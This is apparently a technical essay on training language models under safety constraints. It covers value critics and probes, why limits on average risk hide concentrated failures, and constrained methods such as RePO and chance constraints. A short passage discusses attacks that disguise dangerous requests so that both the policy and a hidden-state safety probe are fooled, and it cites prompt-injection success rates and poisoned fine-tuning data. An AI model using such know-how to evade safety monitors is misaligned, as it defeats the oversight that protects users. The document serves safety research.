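In theory, a critic can improve on a group average because it gives each partial response its own value. A solution that has just gone wrong should have a lower value than the original problem. *Hista and Numca* examines whether critics learn such differences. In its State Value Estimation Benchmark, the policy completes each partial response 20 times, and the mean reward of the completions is the reference value. A method's error is the mean absolute difference between its estimates and these reference values.

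The first test used about 1,000 maths problems, 5,000 partial responses and a critic with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy stayed fixed, so the critic didn't have to track a changing target. On problems it had not trained on, its error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the group average. Even on problems it had trained on, its error was 0.152. Its estimates were mostly close to the group average, so it had learned roughly how hard each problem was but little about how a particular response was going.

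Noise in the reference values hides some of the differences between methods. If the true value is 0.5, even a perfect estimate would differ from a mean of 20 completions by about 0.09 on average.

Critics can be useful despite this weakness. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using PPO with a full-size critic. It averaged 57.2 on 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8 when trained with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that used eight responses per prompt. But PPO needed only one response per prompt, so the greater variety of prompts may explain its small lead.

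*Hista and Numca* proposes two replacements for the critic that combine rewards from several responses to the same prompt. Numca treats the numbers in a solution as milestones and averages the final rewards of all responses that reached the same ones. Hista averages the rewards of responses with similar hidden states (the internal activations the policy computes for each token) and gives more weight to closer matches. For a policy with 3 billion parameters, Hista's error on general maths problems was 0.145, while a trained critic's was 0.187. Numca did best on problems with many numbers (0.132 against 0.159) but was slightly worse than the critic on general maths.

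As the paper describes them, both methods include the response's own reward in the average. If only one response has reached a given set of milestones, Numca's baseline equals that response's reward, and the advantage is zero. The resulting bias is a constant factor for the group mean, but here it varies with the number of matching responses. Better value estimates therefore don't guarantee an unbiased gradient.

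### Reading the value from the policy's hidden states

The method of Choi and colleagues, POISE, also uses hidden states, but it trains a small regression model, called a probe, to turn them into a value. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes two independent responses to each prompt.
2. For each response, the probe receives an average of the hidden states at the end of the prompt, another at the end of the reasoning, and three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens.
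3. The probe's training target is the reward of the other response, so it learns how well the policy does on the prompt, not whether one particular response is correct.
4. The baseline for each response is the probe's prediction from the other response.

The swap in the last step keeps the gradient unbiased, because the two responses are independent given the prompt. POISE also calculates the baselines before it updates the probe with the new rewards. Otherwise, a response's reward could influence its own baseline through the probe's weights.

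In an experiment on maths problems, POISE raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven benchmarks from 25.8% to 50.1%. Without the swap, when each baseline came from the response's own hidden states, the score was only 40.7%, even though that version needed just one response per prompt and could cover twice as many prompts. The score was 47.5% with a probe given only the prompt, and 49.3% with PPO and a full-size critic.

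In the main experiment, the training prompts came from six domains, including maths, code and science. With Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1 on the 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for DAPO. A version that also used two responses per prompt, but took each response's reward directly as the baseline for the other, averaged 56.4. The probe therefore added about 1.7 points, and 1.6 on a second model.

Choi and colleagues also compared the probe with separately trained critics on 20 combinations of model and dataset. In 16 of them, the probe predicted success rates on new prompts with a smaller mean absolute error. On one set of maths problems, its error was 0.141 and the critic's was 0.262. This comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the critic received only the prompt as input and was trained on 4,096 examples, which is few for such a large network.

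### A record of past successes and failures

An ordinary critic needs constant retraining because its weights reflect an earlier version of the policy. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead supply the policy's current ability as an input. Their value model receives a new prompt and 256 other prompts, each of the 256 labeled with whether the policy succeeded on it. A text-embedding model converts the prompts into vectors, and a trained adapter condenses them. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of data, then estimates the probability that the policy will succeed on the new prompt. When the policy changes, V0 needs an updated record of the policy's successes and failures but no retraining.

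V0 learns to predict the policy's success rate over ten sampled responses. With this target alone, V0 could ignore the prompt and predict success whenever the record contains many successes. The training loss therefore also compares pairs of prompts under the same record and penalises V0 for ranking a failed prompt above a solved one. Any part of the score that depends only on the record cancels out of this comparison.

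Zhang and colleagues tested V0 on three policies, using about 247 versions of each, saved at different points in maths training. On prompts outside its training data, V0 ranked a solved prompt above a failed one 69% to 71% of the time, depending on the policy. A conventional critic did so 51% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. V0's mean squared error was between 0.14 and 0.17, or a typical error of about 0.4 in the predicted success rate. Such estimates can help sort prompts by difficulty, but they are far too rough to check a risk limit of 0.3%.

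In their training experiment, Zhang and colleagues used V0 to decide how many responses GRPO should sample for each prompt, so that fewer went to prompts the policy would almost always solve or almost always fail. This improved results on a maths benchmark by about 2%. They didn't use V0 as a baseline, but it would be a valid one as long as its record contained no results from the responses under evaluation.

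A follow-up, *V0.5* (2026), does use V0 for the baseline when there are few responses per prompt. The resulting baseline has a bounded bias but a lower mean squared error. A biased value estimate does not necessarily bias the gradient. In the two-response example, a baseline of 0.7 overestimates the value by 0.2, but the mean update is still correct.

However, sampling more responses for some prompts than for others could distort a safety measurement. If training averages the cost over all responses, prompts with more responses count for more, and the result is no longer the expected risk on the original prompts. Averaging the costs within each prompt first would correct this, as long as every prompt has at least one response.

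### Information that the policy doesn't see

Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic privileged information, as robotics researchers had already done in simulations. In the Sudoku task used by Venkatraman and colleagues, the policy fills in one cell per turn, and the critic also sees the completed grid. Without the completed grid, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a move was right.

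The critic estimates V(h, z), where h is the prompt and the text so far, and z is the privileged information. The gradient stays unbiased if z is independent of the next token given h. A fixed reference answer satisfies this condition, and so do the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. The response's later tokens, its own reward and any later feedback on it don't satisfy it, because they can depend on the next token.

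The critic learns to predict the response's final reward from every point in the text. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction, so a poor critic adds noise but no bias. Many implementations of PPO instead replace part of the actual reward with the critic's later predictions, which can introduce bias. A setting called λ_GAE, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier, controls how much they replace. At 1, they use only the actual reward. Venkatraman and colleagues used 1 in their main experiments. In a separate test, lowering it to about 0.9999 increased the reward, so accepting a small risk of bias can improve task performance.

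They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several reasoning tasks. For short puzzles, the privileged information was the correct answer. For questions about what a program does, it was three other responses and their rewards. The privileged critic produced a higher final reward than an ordinary critic in every setting, and a higher one than the group mean wherever they tested it. The largest gain over the ordinary critic was in Sudoku, where the ordinary critic did worse than the group mean. These results are averages of only two or three training runs, and the runs with critics used more computing power than the group-mean runs.

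Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which combines an ordinary critic with the group mean. Its baseline is (1 − ρ)b + ρV, where b is the leave-one-out mean and V is the critic's estimate. The weight ρ starts at 0 and increases if the critic helps predict rewards. Each batch uses a ρ fitted to earlier batches, because fitting it to the current rewards would make the baseline depend on them. TETHER outperformed the ordinary critic on all four tasks but did worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

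### From task reward to safety cost

None of these papers trained or tested a critic for safety costs. Their experiments all concern task reward, mostly for correct answers to reasoning problems, so it is an inference that these methods also apply to cost critics.

The proofs also hold for costs, because the algebra is the same as for rewards. A cost critic could take as input a human label that marks a prompt as malicious, or the safety rules for that type of request, but not a reviewer's verdict on the response it is evaluating.

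The accuracy may not carry over to predicting violations, because they are much rarer than wrong answers. *Hista and Numca* used only problems that the policy solved between 10% and 80% of the time, and V0's training data contained equal numbers of solved and failed prompts. POISE's probe for Qwen3-4B has 5,123 inputs and learns from about 4,096 recent examples. For the assistant, 4,096 responses would contain only about 12 violations. Mean absolute error would also be misleading, since a critic that always predicted zero would have an error of only 0.3 percentage points.

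Even a prompt-level critic that predicted the exact failure probability for each of the assistant's prompts would explain only about 3% of the variance in cost. The rest comes from chance differences between responses to the same kind of prompt. A critic that updates its estimate as the model writes the response could explain more, so token-level critics with privileged information seem more promising for this purpose.

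### Baseline errors and constraint errors

Errors in a cost estimate only make training noisier if the estimate serves just as a valid baseline, but they can permit real violations if training also uses the estimate to decide whether the policy meets the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.3% and a critic's estimates are always 60% of the true risk. If the Lagrange multiplier depends on these estimates, it stops rising when the estimated risk is 0.3% and the true risk is 0.5%, which is 2,000 more violations per million prompts than the limit allows. More training doesn't fix this, because the policy already appears to meet the limit. If the same critic provides only the baseline, and the multiplier depends on the measured costs of sampled responses, the training target is still a true risk of 0.3%.

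Measured costs are noisy too. With a risk of 0.3%, the mean cost over 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. This noise tends to average out over many updates, unlike a critic's systematic error. But the measurements must be accurate on average, so a classifier that misses violations would cause the same problem as the critic.

A critic can still contribute to the risk estimate if measured costs correct its errors:

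J_C(π) = E[ V̂(x) ] + E[ c(x, y) − V̂(x) ],

where V̂(x) is the critic's estimate for prompt x. The two V̂ terms cancel on average, so the result is correct even if the critic is wrong, provided the critic didn't learn from the responses that supply the correction. A developer could average the first term over a very large set of prompts and the second over a smaller set of scored responses. The gain would be small for the assistant, given how little of the variance a prompt-level critic can explain.

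Underestimating costs is also dangerous in Constrained Policy Optimization and SOOPER, which use cost estimates to determine whether an update or an action is allowed.

### Can an attack mislead both the policy and its critic?

A cost critic that uses the policy's hidden states might fail on the same adversarial inputs as the policy. This is an inference that none of these papers tested.

An attacker might disguise a request for dangerous instructions as a chemistry exam question. If the disguise makes the policy's hidden states resemble those for a harmless question, the policy may comply, and a probe that reads those states may predict a low cost for the same reason. If the probe predicted the same cost for the rare prompts as for ordinary ones, it would estimate the expected risk at 0.2% instead of 0.298%, and the policy would appear to meet a limit of 0.25%.

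The probe may still work when an attack fools the policy. The hidden states may contain signs of harm that have too little influence on the policy's answer, and a probe trained on successful attacks could learn to detect them. In POISE, the hidden states from the reasoning were also more informative than those from the prompt. A probe that uses the reasoning states may detect harmful content once the model starts to write it. However, an attacker with access to the probe could search for inputs that mislead both the probe and the policy.

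If the probe provides only a valid baseline, a separate scorer can still record the violation, and training makes the harmful response less likely. The violation goes unnoticed if the probe's estimate is the only check on the policy's safety. Privileged information from outside the policy, such as a reviewer's label that a prompt is an attack, makes it less likely that the policy and the probe will fail together. This helps only with attacks someone has already recognised.

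## Why does a limit on the average not bound the worst case?

Even an exact value for a policy's expected risk doesn't show which prompts the risk comes from. The expected risk is 0.3% whether the policy fails three times in a thousand on every prompt or always fails on 0.3% of prompts and never on the others. A limit on the mean does little to prevent failures from concentrating on a few prompts, and even less when costs can be negative or when someone chooses the prompts.

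### How many severe cases a small mean allows

Let Z be the cost of a random case, which is never negative, and let τ be the cost at which a case counts as severe. Every severe case adds at least τ to the total and no case subtracts anything, so

E[Z] ≥ τ × Pr(Z ≥ τ), which means Pr(Z ≥ τ) ≤ E[Z] / τ.

Suppose an assistant's expected risk, meaning its average probability of failure across prompts, is 0.3%. By Markov's inequality, at most 3% of prompts can have a failure probability of 10% or more, and at most 0.6% can have one of 50% or more.

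The mean alone can't give a better bound. If Z equals τ with probability μ/τ and 0 otherwise, its mean is μ and the share of severe cases is exactly μ/τ. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses nearly the same construction for language models that lose some of their safety during fine-tuning. There, Z measures how much worse the model has become on a safety example, and only cases strictly above τ count. A mean of at most μ is compatible with a share α of such cases whenever ατ < μ (Proposition 2.1). In the proof, Z is slightly above τ with probability α and 0 otherwise. Because the threshold is strict, the share can get arbitrarily close to μ/τ but can't reach it.

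A developer could still control severe cases by limiting the mean, but the limit would have to be very strict. In their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab allow degradation above 0.1 on at most 5% of examples. To guarantee this through the mean, the average degradation would have to stay at or below 0.005. That limit would rule out a model with a degradation of 0.01 on every example, even though 0.01 is far below the 0.1 threshold.

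Markov's inequality limits how common severe cases are, but not how severe they can be. If costs have no upper limit, the mean can be 0.003 even when one case per million costs 3,000.

Training can produce distributions like these. In the earlier example with three possible responses, a single Lagrange multiplier left a 68% chance of a harmful answer on 1% of prompts.

### Negative costs

Markov's inequality fails if costs can be negative, as they can in Safe RLHF. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the cost model learns from safety labels. The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and the loss includes −ln σ(s × c), where c is the predicted cost and σ is the logistic function. For a safe response, this term keeps shrinking as c falls, so it sets no lower limit on c.

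Very safe responses can then offset unsafe ones, so the mean in the earlier example could be −3 even though harm was frequent. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They observed it in a real model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected constraint did not make the model safer, which makes sense because the multiplier does not rise while the mean is within the limit. Their method, which counts negative costs as zero, reduced the number of unsafe responses.

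A weaker bound survives if costs have a known minimum of −m. Adding m to every cost makes them all non-negative, so Markov's inequality gives

Pr(Z ≥ τ) ≤ (E[Z] + m) / (τ + m).

If response scores average 0, cannot fall below −10, and count as severe at 5 or above, up to two thirds of responses can be severe. For example, the average is 0 when two thirds of responses score +5 and one third score −10. With a minimum of −95, up to 95% can be severe, and with no minimum, the share can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

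### A new assistant with a lower average risk

The remaining examples use costs of 0 and 1, so costs can't offset each other. Suppose the developer trains a new version of the assistant that fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 19% of rare ones. As before, rare prompts make up 1% of all prompts.

| | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary prompts | 0.2% | 0.1% |
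| Failure rate on rare prompts | 10% | 19% |
| Expected risk | 0.298% | 0.289% |
| Failures per million prompts | 2,980 | 2,890 |
| Failures on rare prompts, per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Chance of at least one failure in ten rare prompts | 65% | 88% |

The new policy meets the fixed limit of 0.3% and a relative constraint with ε = 0. It is safer on average but nearly twice as likely to fail on the rare prompts.

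Its advantage depends on the mix of prompts staying almost exactly the same. If rare prompts make up a share s of the total, the new policy is riskier than the reference when

0.1(1 − s) + 19s > 0.2(1 − s) + 10s,

which means s > 1.1%. A small change in who uses the assistant is enough to reverse the comparison, without any attacker.

Someone who sends only rare prompts faces a failure rate of 19% under the new policy and 10% under the reference. If each attempt fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 88% under the new policy and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% under the reference. A user who sends ten random prompts has about a 2.9% chance of seeing a failure under either policy.

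### Repeated attempts when some targets are harder

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that q is the same for every attempt. If some scenarios are easier to attack than others, the average success rate of one attempt doesn't determine the success rate of many attempts.

Suppose a single attack succeeds 3.1% of the time on average across scenarios. If every scenario has this success rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds in 38% of scenarios. If the attack always works in 3.1% of scenarios and never in the rest, 15 attempts succeed in only 3.1% of scenarios. With independent attempts, any figure between these two is possible.

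Published results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, fall between these extremes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts.

An earlier model shows the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The reported rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The calculation also assumes independence, so an attacker who learns from each failure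 may succeed more often than it predicts.

### How far risk can rise when the inputs change

The mean does limit risk under a new mix of prompts, as long as the mix doesn't change too much. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x in training and D′(x) its probability in use. Suppose that no prompt becomes more than w times as likely, so D′(x) ≤ wD(x) for every x. If costs are never negative,

Σ D′(x) risk(x) ≤ w Σ D(x) risk(x),

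so the expected risk rises at most w-fold. The argument is the same as for the cap on the likelihood ratio, but it applies to prompts instead of responses. The table shows the bound for the new policy as rare prompts become more common.

| Share of rare prompts in use | w | Bound on expected risk | Actual expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.289% | 0.289% |
| 5% | 5 | 1.445% | 1.045% |
| 20% | 20 | 5.78% | 3.88% |
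| 100% | 100 | 28.9% | 19% |

The same bound applies to groups of users. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) studies the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. If a group sends 5% of all prompts, any particular prompt can be at most 20 times as common among its prompts as among everyone's, so w is 20. If the group sends all of the rare prompts, they make up 20% of its prompts, and its expected risk is 3.88%. This is the highest possible expected risk for a group of that size, because it is the average over the riskiest 5% of prompts, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

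An attacker who sends a single prompt over and over raises its probability from p to 1, so w = 1/p and

risk(x) ≤ J_C(π) / p.

If a prompt or kind of prompt makes up 10% of the total, the new policy's failure rate on it can be at most 2.89%. If it makes up only 0.2%, the bound is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. In general, a limit of d constrains only kinds of prompt whose share is larger than d. Almost every individual prompt a person could write is far rarer than 0.3%.

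A limit on the average doesn't bound failures on a prompt that had probability zero in training, because the policy could fail on it every time without changing the average. Statistical methods that correct for a change in inputs have to exclude this case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) assumes that every input possible in testing was also possible in training, and that the ratio of its test probability to its training probability is known. Even then, one term in its bound requires the sample size to grow with the square of the largest ratio. If some prompts became 100 times as likely, that term would require 10,000 times as much data.

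The value of w is an assumption about future users. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes the common assumption that the ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ for some chosen Γ. This can be reasonable when a population changes gradually, but an attacker has no reason to keep the ratio within those bounds.

### Unlucky samples, rare inputs and chosen inputs

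A policy with a low average risk can still fail in three ways. It may produce a bad response to a prompt it usually handles well, a user may happen to send a rare prompt that it handles badly, or an attacker may choose a prompt because the policy fails on it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often random sampling produces harmful answers. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The requests were the same in both cases, so the additional failures came from the models' random sampling.

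Angell and colleagues also show how to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and reweight the answers as conformal policy control does. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with the same number of samples would usually find no harmful answers at that rate.

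Rare inputs become a problem as the number of users grows. The chance that at least one prompt is of the rare kind is 63% among 100 random prompts to the assistant, and among 1,000 such a prompt is almost certain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish two risks in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n prompts, and the aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n responses is a failure. For the new assistant and 1,000 random prompts, the worst-query risk is almost certainly 19% and the aggregate risk is about 94%.

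Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest failure probability of any prompt in a larger set. They convert each tested prompt's failure probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to predict the highest score in the larger set. From tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

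These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues exclude opponents who adapt their prompts to the model. Such an opponent can search for prompts that no ordinary user would send, so it no longer matters how often those prompts occur in normal use.

A developer calculating the worst case should also separate luck from choice. Duchi and colleagues warn against reweighting inputs and outcomes together, because this selects cases that turned out badly by chance. For the assistant, the worst 1% of prompt-response pairs includes every failure, so its failure rate is 28.9%, compared with 19% for the worst 1% of prompts. An attacker can choose the prompt but not the policy's random draw, so 19% is the relevant figure for one attempt, though resending the prompt gives the attacker more draws.

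### What a test without failures can show

Under a limit of 0.3%, as mentioned earlier, a policy with no failures needs at least 998 tests to pass with 95% confidence. The figure comes from the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests. A model that passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate. The next table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model passes with no failures.

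| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to detect common failures, but finding no harmful responses provides little evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact confidence interval then has a lower bound of zero, so the result doesn't prove that the risk is positive either.

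The upper bound applies to the mean over the tested distribution. Suppose an assistant passes 1,000 random prompts without a failure, and ten of those prompts are of a rare kind. The bound on its expected risk is 0.3%, but the bound on its failure rate for rare prompts, from ten tests, is 26%. The test gives no bound for kinds of prompt it leaves out. Kaur makes the same argument in general terms. If all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples, but that makes up nearly all of real use, the failure rate in use can still be close to 100% after a test with no failures.

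Results for Claude Opus 4.6 show this kind of difference. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is about 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

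The rule of three also requires independent tests, but many test sets contain variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

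When a human tester adapts each prompt to the previous answer, the whole campaign counts as one test, so a hundred unsuccessful prompts from it don't establish a bound of 3%. But one good campaign can be more informative than many fixed prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a tester would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. This comparison requires the tester's success rates against both kinds of model, which developers rarely report.

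### When the average is the right measure

If no opponent chooses the inputs and harms add up, the mean is the right quantity to limit, because the expected total harm is the number of cases multiplied by the mean cost. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, which produce one harmful response per day on average.

Under these conditions, the developer may be right to prefer the new assistant. It causes 90 fewer failures per million prompts, so if all failures are equally harmful, rejecting it to protect the rare prompts would increase the total harm. Users who send rare prompts could still reasonably object to how the harm is distributed.

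The mean also determines the aggregate risk when prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. With one response per prompt, the chance of at least one failure in n prompts is 1 − (1 − J_C(π))ⁿ, no matter how the risk varies between prompts.

A very small expected risk also protects common inputs. If the expected risk is one in a million, the failure rate is at most 0.01% for any kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the total, and at most 0.1% for any kind that makes up 0.1%. A developer who can lower the expected risk this far protects most users, even without knowing what those kinds of prompt are.

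The case for the mean is weaker when a single failure could be catastrophic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty, rather than judging safety by expected outcomes. A developer could try to keep using a limit on the mean by giving catastrophes a very high cost. If a catastrophe costs 1 million and the limit on the mean is 0.3, then by Markov's inequality the probability of a catastrophe is at most 3 in 10 million per case. To confirm this by testing alone, the developer would need about 10 million independent tests without a catastrophe, drawn from the prompts users will actually send.

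## Which constraints limit the failures that an average hides?

A developer worried about severe or concentrated failures can change what the limit applies to. The mildest change stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, and the strictest requires every run to stay within the limit. Stricter constraints generally reduce reward more and require more data or computation.

### No credit for very safe responses

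Peng and colleagues keep the strict requirement that Du and colleagues relaxed, a cost of at most 0 for every response the model can sample, but express it through a different average. They replace each cost C with the rectified cost max(C, 0), which is never negative. Its mean can therefore be zero only if violations have probability zero:

E[ max(C(x, y), 0) ] = 0 exactly when C(x, y) ≤ 0 with probability 1.

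If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, their ordinary mean is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0. The rectified mean counts negative costs as 0, so it is 2.5 and exceeds the limit.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which Peng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, maximises the mean reward minus λ times the mean rectified cost, with the usual KL penalty. Each update has four steps:

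1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and a reward model and a cost model score the responses.
2. The algorithm separates the safe responses (cost of 0 or less) from the unsafe ones.
3. Safe responses train the policy on reward alone. Unsafe responses train it on (L_r − λL_c) / (1 + λ), where L_r and L_c are PPO's clipped objectives for reward and cost.
4. The weight λ rises by a step size times the batch's mean rectified cost, up to a fixed maximum.

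The algorithm has to sort responses by their actual cost because PPO trains on advantages, which compare a response with what the policy usually does. An unsafe response to a difficult prompt can have a lower cost than the policy's usual response to that prompt, so the algorithm would miss it if it set negative advantages to zero.

The weight λ never falls, because the rectified cost is never negative. It also isn't a true Lagrange multiplier, because the theorem of Paternain and colleagues requires a policy that keeps its cost strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a mean rectified cost below zero. As in the earlier example with three responses, no finite multiplier removes harmful answers completely. Once λ reaches its maximum, RePO trains against a fixed penalty. Training therefore approaches the strict requirement, but nothing guarantees that the final policy meets it.

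The model that RePO improved in the previous section already met the limit on mean cost, but Peng and colleagues started their main experiments from two models with mean costs well above it. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Mean cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
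|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
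| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar mean costs, but Safe RLHF produced unsafe responses more than twice as often (9.4% against 3.9%). RePO was also more helpful than Safe RLHF on both models. One likely reason is that an ordinary cost penalty rewards the policy for making a safe response even safer, which can reduce helpfulness without preventing any violation. The Llama results are the cleaner comparison because Peng and colleagues trained all the methods from the same starting model, whereas for Alpaca-7B they used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other groups had already released.

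The 96% figure is weaker evidence of near-universal safety than it appears, because the same cost model guided the training and scored the results. GPT-4 classified 28% of the best model's responses as unsafe. That test used mostly different prompts, so the gap reflects both the change of evaluator and the change of prompts.

RePO's requirement covers only the prompts in the dataset and depends on the cost model's scores. Training can penalise only the violations that appear in its samples. A harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 won't appear in most batches, and until it does, no penalty directly lowers its probability.

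### A limit on the share of cases that get worse

A chance constraint tolerates some bad cases but limits how many there are. Entesari and Fazlyab use one to protect a model's safety during supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Their safety dataset contains prompts x_i, each with a safe response y_i. For each example, the degradation is

Δ_i = ln π_ref(y_i | x_i) − ln π(y_i | x_i),

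which is positive if fine-tuning has made the safe response less probable. The constraint is

(share of examples with Δ_i > τ) ≤ α.

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 5%. Since e^−0.1 is about 0.905, an example counts as a violation if its safe response has lost more than about 9.5% of its probability.

Gradient-based training can't use this share directly. A tiny change in the model's weights usually pushes no example across the threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp,

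φ(Δ) = max( 1 + k(Δ − τ), 0 ),

where k sets the slope. The ramp is above 1 for every violation and never negative, so its mean is at least as large as the share of violations. Keeping the mean of φ at or below α therefore guarantees the chance constraint on the dataset.

The price of this upper bound depends on k. The experiments use k = 10 with τ = 0.1, which simplifies the ramp to max(10Δ, 0). The condition then becomes

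mean of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

This is the strict limit that Markov's inequality gave in the previous section, except that improvements on some examples no longer offset losses on others. A single example with a degradation of 25 would use up the total degradation allowed across all 5,000 examples. A steeper ramp with k = 100 is zero for degradations below 0.09 but gives more weight to large ones, so a degradation of 0.2 counts as 11 violations instead of 2.

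To enforce the limit, Entesari and Fazlyab correct each training step before taking it. Let L be the fine-tuning loss and let g be the mean of φ minus α, so that g ≤ 0 means the model is within the limit. Ordinary training moves in the direction −∇L. The corrected direction is the closest one to it that satisfies

∇g · direction ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive constant. The solution is

−∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max( 0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖² ).

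Suppose that the model has two parameters and that ordinary training would move them by (1, 1). If ∇g is (1, 0), only the first component affects safety. At the limit, where g = 0, the corrected direction is (0, 1). If the model is under the limit, with κg = −0.3 for example, the direction is (0.3, 1). If it is over the limit and κg = 0.2, the direction is (−0.2, 1), which moves the model back towards safety.

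This λ is computed from the current gradients, whereas a Lagrange multiplier builds up over many updates while violations continue. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate. To a first approximation, each step is then allowed to use all the remaining slack and must remove any existing excess.

The guarantee assumes exact values of g and its gradient, but each step estimates them from ten safety examples. At a violation rate of 5%, ten examples contain an average of 0.5 violations. A stricter limit can compensate for some of this noise.

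### How well the chance constraint preserved safety

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method against poisoned data. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses to produce the reference policy. They then fine-tuned it for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half ordinary task examples and half harmful prompts with harmful answers. The harm score is the share of responses to 700 new harmful prompts that a classifier gave a harm probability above 0.4. The table shows the results when the ordinary task was SST-2, which is to classify a text as positive or negative.

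| Model | Original model | Reference policy | Fine-tuned without defence | Fine-tuned with chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.430 | 0.350 | 0.546 | 0.340 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.434 | 0.546 | 0.670 | 0.539 |
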